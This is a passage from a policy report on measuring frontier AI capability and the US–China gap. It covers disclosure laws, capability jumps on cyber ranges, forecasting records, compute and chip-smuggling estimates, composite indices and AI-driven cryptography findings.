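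Counting output has problems too. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied at least a doubling of each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Estimates for this one company in one year ranged from two times to 12, partly because they measured different things.

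### What the law requires companies to disclose

Companies decide for themselves whether to invite METR in. Kwon and Casper examined what four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, would require companies to disclose about models they use only internally.

| Rules | Is internal use covered? | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a model to its own use in the EU | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only once a model is on the market |
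| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" use, which the law does not define | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in nearly the same words, for models with a link to New York | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Partly: developers must supply materials, but the penalty of a ban applies only to outside release | Code, training data and model weights, on request |

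Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, the first of which is unclear scope. For example, the EU exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models should not qualify, but the boundary is untested.

Rules designed for products rely on a release, when an inspector can check a finished version. An internal model may never reach that point. A company could assess a model in January, then train it on company code and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model might be much more capable, even though the company considered no single change large enough to report.

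The third gap is that regulators may not know what to ask for. An internal model doesn't attract the users, researchers and journalists who would draw attention to a released one. The proposed federal law would let officials request a model's weights, but only from a developer they already knew the law covered. New York's register helps identify developers, but it lists companies rather than their models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear power stations, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

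The state laws also require companies to report on catastrophic risk rather than on how US capability compares with other countries'. A company could file an accurate quarterly summary without stating when it finished its best model or how far that model is ahead of the one it sells. California is allowed, but not required, to share its reports with the federal government. These rules provide almost no information about China's capability, because none of them covers a model that a Chinese company uses only in China.

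## Can ability jump between one measurement and the next?

Tests and company reports arrive weeks or months apart, and a model may be far more capable at one than at the one before. Such a jump can mean several things. Developers may have found a training method that speeds up all later progress. The model may have improved steadily until it was reliable enough to finish a job it used to fail. Or it may have had the ability for months before anyone tested for it. The difference matters to a government because a new method makes old forecasts unreliable, whereas evaluators can sometimes predict when a steadily improving model will become reliable enough, and can find untested abilities by testing more.

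### Thirty steps in a row

Many useful tasks require a series of steps, and a mistake in any one of them spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing all n steps is p^n. On a 30-step task, a model that is 90% reliable per step succeeds about 4% of the time (0.9^30), while one that is 98% reliable succeeds about 55% of the time.

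The gain in reliability behind that leap can be ordinary. On CAISI's scale, raising reliability from 90% to 98% takes 294 points, or about five months at the frontier's recent pace of nearly 60 points a month. The table shows a model that starts at 80% reliability and improves at that pace.

| Months elapsed (approximate) | Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.1% |
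| 2.5 | 90% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 21% |
| 7.5 | 98% | 55% |
| 10 | 99% | 74% |
| 17 | 99.9% | 97% |

An evaluator who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no successes for ten weeks and then many in quick succession. Scoring single steps as well would show steady improvement, which the evaluator could use to predict the sudden rise in finished tasks.

The practical value of a constant lead therefore changes over time. With a five-month gap between two countries, the leader may finish the 30-step task 55% of the time and the follower 4%. Nine months later the figures are 97% and 85%, although the lead is still five months.

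Real models can also recover from mistakes. If a model notices every failed step and can retry it once, its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of finishing all 30 steps rises from 4% to 74%. A model that learns to check its own work could therefore improve suddenly, even if its first attempts were no better. But if it can never do one of the steps, its chance of finishing stays at zero, however good it is at the other 29.

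### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score stays near zero until the model is reliable on each digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

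They did not claim that models can never gain an ability suddenly. Partial credit makes progress easier to forecast, but a nearly correct sum is still wrong, and a nearly complete cyberattack may achieve nothing. Governments therefore need both scores that give partial credit and scores that count only complete success.

### UK AISI's simulated networks

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network whose 32 steps would take a person 20 hours, by UK AISI's estimate. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished and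 averaged 16 steps. The completion rate therefore rose from zero to three in ten between the two models, while the average number of steps rose by little more than a third.

The simple formula fits these results only roughly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five, and a model that averaged 22 would finish nearly half. Both models finished less often than that. Some steps were probably much harder than others, although with ten attempts per model, the difference could be due to luck.

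AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before, in three out of ten. A government that had recorded the April result under "Mythos Preview" would have had an outdated figure, even though the model's name had not changed.

UK AISI spent five months designing and building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

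*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

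The test conditions limit what the result means for real networks. UK AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not describe the public versions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits:

- The network had automated protection software, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- UK AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.
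- The software lacked recent security updates.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.
- A mistake in setting up the network gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended.

The set-up mistake made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended. The mistake explains less of the difference between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed. UK AISI also thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the results.

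GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is good evidence that the ability was new, rather than one that older models had but nobody had tested. A threshold probably explains part of the change. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. A model with 94% reliability per step would finish a 30-step chain only 16% of the time, so a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long chain. Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

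UK AISI also saw behaviour it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This looks more like a new way of working than a higher success rate at old skills. It is unclear how far this extends, because Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets, and "hardened" has no standard meaning.

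Whether the result surprised people depended on whether they had seen the model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability, one level above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was the NCSC's public response to the December results, but readers of OpenAI's announcement had already learned of much of that change.

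### Abilities that nobody had looked for

Results can jump because people test more. In April 2026, the selected users of Mythos Preview began searching their own software for flaws to repair. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives another possible explanation for this apparent leap in AI's ability to find flaws. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations were also searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. The new model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners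 had already checked, and raised four false alarms.

Epoch found a much clearer jump in a related skill, turning known flaws into working attacks. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This evidence is better because old and new models attempted the same tasks. Epoch could not make the same comparison for finding flaws in source code because it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that skill.

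An evaluator who suspects that an ability is old can give an earlier model the same task, tools and budget. If the earlier model succeeds, the ability already existed and only the search for it is new. Evaluators can run this test even years later on a Chinese model whose weights are public, but a foreign company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

### Reasoning models and the pace of progress

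The best-documented change of method is the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast.

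Progress on Epoch AI's general index sped up from six points a year to 14. The initial jump came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, when o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 in December. At the older pace, that six-point gain would have taken a year.

The fourth measure, built from a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch had only about a year of earlier results, though, so Epoch could have missed a real acceleration.

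At about the same time, models also began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and users used more computing power for each answer. Epoch cannot say how much each change contributed, and several other accelerating curves fit any single measure well. The date of the break is also uncertain. Another Epoch AI analysis puts it in April 2024 for Epoch's index, five months before o1-mini appeared, and in October for METR's time horizons.

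UK AISI had the same trouble while the change was happening. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The first figure implies nearly threefold growth in a year and the second nearly sixfold, so a government plan based on the first could have been badly outdated within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. When UK AISI reported this in May, it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

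### The record of forecasts

If forecasters could predict such changes, a government would have less need to measure them quickly. Their recent record is mixed, and most of their errors were underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd found that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked quite well.

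Todd's own forecasts were among the better ones, but he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40.7% at the end of 2025, and models reached 94% by September 2026.

Shorter-term forecasts have done better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual result was 72.6%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. One test is limited evidence, but hacking is the field where governments most need warning.

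Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027, made detailed predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. A government that assumed AI would beat every forecast would therefore also have been wrong.

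### What a smooth average hides

Epoch's general index has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, so a government worried about jumps may only need to extend the line. Even Mythos Preview may have been on trend, according to outside estimates that Todd reported in the spring, though these were converted from Anthropic's own figures and were not an official Epoch score.

However, the same model was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch's cyber index. An average over many subjects can easily hide a jump in one of them. Suppose an index gives five subjects equal weight, and a new model suddenly gains 294 points in cyber alone, the same gain that lifts the chance of finishing a 30-step task from 4% to 55%. The average rises by 59 points, which is about one month of normal progress, and few analysts would notice it.

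A smooth index is still useful for estimating how many months separate two countries overall. A military planner who cares about one ability has to track it separately and accept a noisier measurement. Even with about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch's range for Mythos Preview is wide, at three to 13 months. Separate tracking can also fail if the tests are poorly chosen. Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, partly because the benchmarks were nearly saturated and partly because some testers used an early, weaker version of the model.

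### How quickly measurements age

Steady progress alone is enough to make a measurement out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, then after t months the frontier horizon has grown by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6).

During a three-month delay, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.8, so a horizon of 27 hours would have become 48 hours. The factor is 3.2 after six months and about ten after a year. The delay includes the time a company used the model before releasing it and the time evaluators took to test it and publish their results. If cyber ability grew at METR's pace for software, it would have multiplied by 2.6 during the five months UK AISI spent building Zero Energy.

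Comparisons between countries go out of date more slowly than absolute measurements. If both countries' horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, and an old estimate of the lead may still be about right. But a single strong release can change the comparison in a day, as many observers thought DeepSeek R1 had done in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Officials can adjust an old horizon for its age by multiplying it by the growth expected since it was measured. This works while the trend holds and the score is above zero. It would not have helped with Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was zero, because multiplying zero by 1.8 gives zero.

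## Can chips and data centres be counted instead?

A government that cannot test every model could count the machines that train and run them. Like the warships of 1922, the chips that provide AI's computing power, or compute, are physical objects. Only a few companies design advanced chips, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon in America and Huawei in China. Data centres house tens of thousands of them, and satellites can photograph the power supplies and cooling equipment. Compute is also linked to capability, because a developer with more of it can train larger models and try more experiments. The United States has the most compute, and every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

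### Who has how much

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the arithmetic speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so a newer chip may count as several.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage to estimate how many chips exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) then estimates who owns them, using financial filings, capital spending and studies of large data centres. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute and five American companies owned more than 70%. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total.

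Customs records show a different split. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. An older estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), based on a database of individual machines, was about 75% and 15%. The American advantage is therefore about fivefold when counting large machines, sevenfold when counting deliveries, and fourteenfold when counting ownership.

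The Chinese data in these comparisons are less reliable. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch's Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned data centres because they had too little information.

Analysts can also estimate the compute at a single site. Almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives a rough chip count. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines this method with company disclosures and evidence about which chips Huawei had available. It estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing and as much compute as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site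 in Tennessee, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

The method depends on knowing which chips a data centre contains. Horinger's figures work out at about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, or about 1,100 watts each. An analyst who applied OpenAI's ratio to Horinger would estimate that it had about 156,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice Epoch's estimate.

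### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. It claimed R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Its technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which commentators compared with the billions that American companies were spending. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia's share price fell 17% in a day.

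The $5.6 million was a notional rental bill. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first American export rules, and DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

That is about 57 days of computing on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek said in the same report that the sum excluded earlier research and trial runs on the model's design and data. It also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that produced R1.

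The excluded research can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. So $5.6 million is a reasonable price for repeating V3's training once the method is known, but we can infer little from it about what DeepSeek spent to find the method, and comparing it with an American company's whole budget was a mistake.

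V3 was still a problem for anyone trying to track AI by counting chips. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, its 2,048 chips need a little over two megawatts, less than 2% of Horinger's supply. A cluster of that size would be very hard to pick out by satellite among China's ordinary data centres.

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an early 2025 opinion column in The Cipher Brief, notes that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised by DeepSeek. The company appeared to have come close to the frontier with far less compute than they had thought necessary. Its new methods also undercut the belief that Chinese developers could only imitate. It had also been easy to dismiss DeepSeek as a side project of its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

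The column argues that signs of DeepSeek's progress were visible to anyone who knew where to look. Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its models. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered model developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards the cost of compute. DeepSeek had also put a preview of R1 online in November 2024, two months before the full release. But such signs are much easier to identify in hindsight. Other Chinese start-ups also had flattering profiles and subsidised compute, and the column doesn't say how many of them failed.

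The column infers from the officials' surprise that American intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research. That may be right, but most of the record is classified, and officials would have been just as surprised if analysts had written a warning that nobody read or believed. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, which suggests that people in government knew of the company, but not that anyone had assessed what it could do.

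### The same result for less compute

DeepSeek's efficiency was an early and striking example of a general trend. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year two years later.

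Better algorithms explain only part of the fall in price, because chips also improve and competition reduces profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline, by a factor of five to ten a year, and attributed about a factor of three to algorithms after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition.

These rates show how quickly a difference in compute can be offset. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a country with 1/k of the leader's compute can produce as much of that result as the leader does today after

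12 × ln k / ln r months.

The United States has a 7.2-fold advantage in compute (72% against 10%). If the cost of running a model of a given capability falls 3-fold a year, the country with 10% would need about 22 months to match the current American level, or about nine months if the cost falls 13-fold a year. The nine-month figure is too short, because part of the 13-fold fall comes from better chips, which a count of compute already includes. The United States would also improve in the meantime, and the cost of training models may fall at a different rate from the cost of running them.

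Arithmetic speed is also an incomplete measure of a chip, because running a model depends heavily on how fast the chip moves data in and out of memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. DeepSeek tested this directly in its January 2025 paper on R1, training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series in two ways. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 47%. Training it instead on answers generated by R1 brought the score to 72.6%, with much less compute. On CAISI's scale, that difference is about 190 points, or more than three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Anyone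 judging the second model only by the compute used to train it would have badly underestimated it.

In that case the answers came from DeepSeek's own model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't tell how much of DeepSeek's progress came from this, since a finished model contains no record of where each ability came from.

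Distillation has limits, and DeepSeek's researchers wrote that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Compute may therefore be a better guide to which country will lead than to how far behind the other will be.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips do not appear in company accounts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

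The first estimate starts with chips leaving lawful supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared, most of them in two cases. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Epoch reduced the total because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch guesses that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, but its range runs from 10% to 80%, and the estimate is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

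The second approach multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It gave a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with about 530,000 from the first approach. The estimates are close enough to be somewhat reassuring, but both rely heavily on the same journalism.

Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or its own production. The table adds the smuggled chips.

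| China, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Smuggled | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Smuggled share | 19% | 35% | 57% |

Even the high total is about half of what Google alone owned. Smuggling makes it very uncertain how much China has, but it doesn't change which country has more.

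Trade statistics offer a partial check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Regulators could also check where the chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in location verification, which would help show whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be.

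Legal imports can change suddenly too. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so approving these imports could add the equivalent of a third of the central estimate of China's total for 2025. Domestic production is easier to bound. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

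Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure would increase the central total in the table by more than half. Counting chips by location would credit them to Malaysia or another host country, while counting by ownership would credit them to the cloud company.

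That forecast came out in October, when American export controls still generally allowed such rentals. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. American officials could also learn from licence applications who rents what, which customs records do not show. The stakes seem high for Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to foreign data centres entirely.

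### Training, research or customers?

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they are being used for. A data centre used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions, and a rival who confuses the two might sabotage the wrong one.

Much of the world's AI compute has little to do with frontier models. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that most of it probably went to users other than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates for these five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of a world total of about 20 million. The ranges are wide even for American companies. Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

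Developers also divide their compute between serving users and doing research and training. OpenAI used about half for each in 2025. Suppose a Chinese developer has a fifth of OpenAI's compute but fewer customers, so it can use 80% for research and training. OpenAI then has five times as much compute in total, but only about three times as much for research and training. No comparable public estimates exist for the leading Chinese developers, so an analyst has to guess how they divide their compute.

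### How many copies can a country run?

Compute is a much better measure of how much AI work a country can do with a model it already has. The number of copies it can run at once is roughly

N = C × f / a,

where C is the country's compute, f is the share it uses for running models, and a is the compute that one copy needs. If two countries have equally good models with the same a, and use the same share of their compute to run them, the number of copies depends only on C. At 72% and 10% of the world's compute, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. Tests of the two models would show a tie.

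*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run worldwide. High-speed memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so the estimate starts from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027, converts them into a number of chips, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's best models, agents on these chips could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An employee works 40 hours a week and an agent can work all 168, so this means about 33 million to 167 million agents running at once.

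The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs much less computing power. With 10% of the chips, China could run 190 million of these agents. The United States, with 72%, could run 24 million to 120 million agents on its best models. China would then have more agents despite having far fewer chips, although American companies could also run models that need less computing power.

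How much the extra copies help depends on the work. Thousands of agents can search different programs for security flaws at the same time, and the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem show that large groups can cooperate on at least some hard problems. But if a weaker model always fails at one step of a task, more copies of it will not complete the task.

### One score for a whole country

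A composite index combines many indicators into one score, so its makers don't have to choose between models, chips and use. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, October 2025) scored the United States 68.1 and China 59.4 out of 100. It drew on patents, publications, investment, graduates, government policies, robot installations and surveys of AI use. Li and Yin scored each country on each indicator by where it fell between a fixed low value and a fixed high value, then combined the indicators into seven dimensions.

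Li and Yin report how many points each dimension added to the total. Dividing those points by the dimension's weight gives its score out of 100.

| Dimension | Weight | US score | China score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 57 | 52 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 74 | 56 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 86 | 67 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 60 | 58 |
| AI for science | 10% | 72 | 69 |
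| Policy and governance | 10% | 89 | 53 |
| Social impact | 10% | 41 | 70 |

The United States keeps its lead under some changes to the weights. It leads by 68 to 61 if all seven dimensions count equally, and by nearly 20 points if only technical performance counts. But if policy and governance is dropped and its 10% goes to social impact, which covers how widely people accept and use AI, the lead shrinks from almost nine points under the original weights to about two. China draws level once social impact has about 31% of the weight and the other weights shrink in proportion.

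Li and Yin chose their weights partly by expert judgement, and no experiment could show that industry should count for 20% rather than 30%. The results also depend on the anchors, the high and low values set for each indicator. Doubling the distance between them halves the gap between the two countries on that indicator. Li and Yin don't list the anchors they used, so readers can try other weights but not other anchors.

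Compute is not one of the index's seven dimensions. The discussion of technical performance instead cites counts of notable models in 2024, 40 from the United States and 15 from China. A country could raise its count by releasing several mediocre models without improving its best one. Li and Yin also acknowledge that the index does not fully capture the surge in general-purpose models during 2024.

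## Why do governments depend on companies to know their own country's strength?

A government could learn more about its country's best model by asking the company that trained it than by counting the company's chips. The US government rarely had to ask companies about nuclear weapons. It paid for the first atomic bombs, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it the owner of the country's weapons material and the plants that produced it. Universities and companies ran many of the laboratories and factories under government contracts, and officials could go in and count what the contractors had made.

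Companies own the frontier AI models and the data behind them, and they employ most of the people who understand them. In congressional testimony after the DeepSeek surprise, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, described the people who build and test the best models as "almost entirely outside government". Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with national security officials, said in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) that the private sector had never before developed such a consequential American technology on its own. The contrast with nuclear weapons is sound, but the claim is debatable for electricity, one of her examples, since private companies built the first American power stations.

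Mulligan also said that officials needed to see inside the leading companies before they released new models, but that this was not yet routine. It happened when employees such as Mulligan chose to talk to the government. The 2024 election then replaced many of the officials the companies had briefed, and by Mulligan's account it took six months or more for the conversations to resume with new people. Companies also designed demonstrations for officials, showing, for instance, how a model could help develop drones or analyse satellite images. A demonstration can make a new ability easy to grasp, but the company chooses the task, and officials don't learn how often the model fails.

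No single company knows the capabilities of all the country's best models. OpenAI can test its own unreleased models, but it can't test Anthropic's and Google's until they are released. A country's frontier is set by the best model any of its companies has, so leaving one company out can make the estimate too low but not too high. If three companies are equally likely to have the best model and a government hears from only two, the government has a one in three chance of missing the best model. A government that heard from all three would know more about the country's position than any of the companies does.

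### The cryptography discoveries

In late 2026 the US government learned from AI companies that their models could find weaknesses in internet cryptography, the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and messages secret. The companies had already published some findings of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 28 July 2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature method, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

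Companies shared other findings with the government in secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

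The administration asked the three companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal it. VandeHei could not confirm whether all three had agreed, but *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cited two unnamed people who said they had. Anthropic had reportedly held back since October, and Google's research had almost stopped in November.

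On 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". However, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government.

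The agencies wrote that they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies". That was sensible, because the companies knew the most about the discoveries. But the government therefore relied on them both to learn of the problem and to help judge how serious it was.

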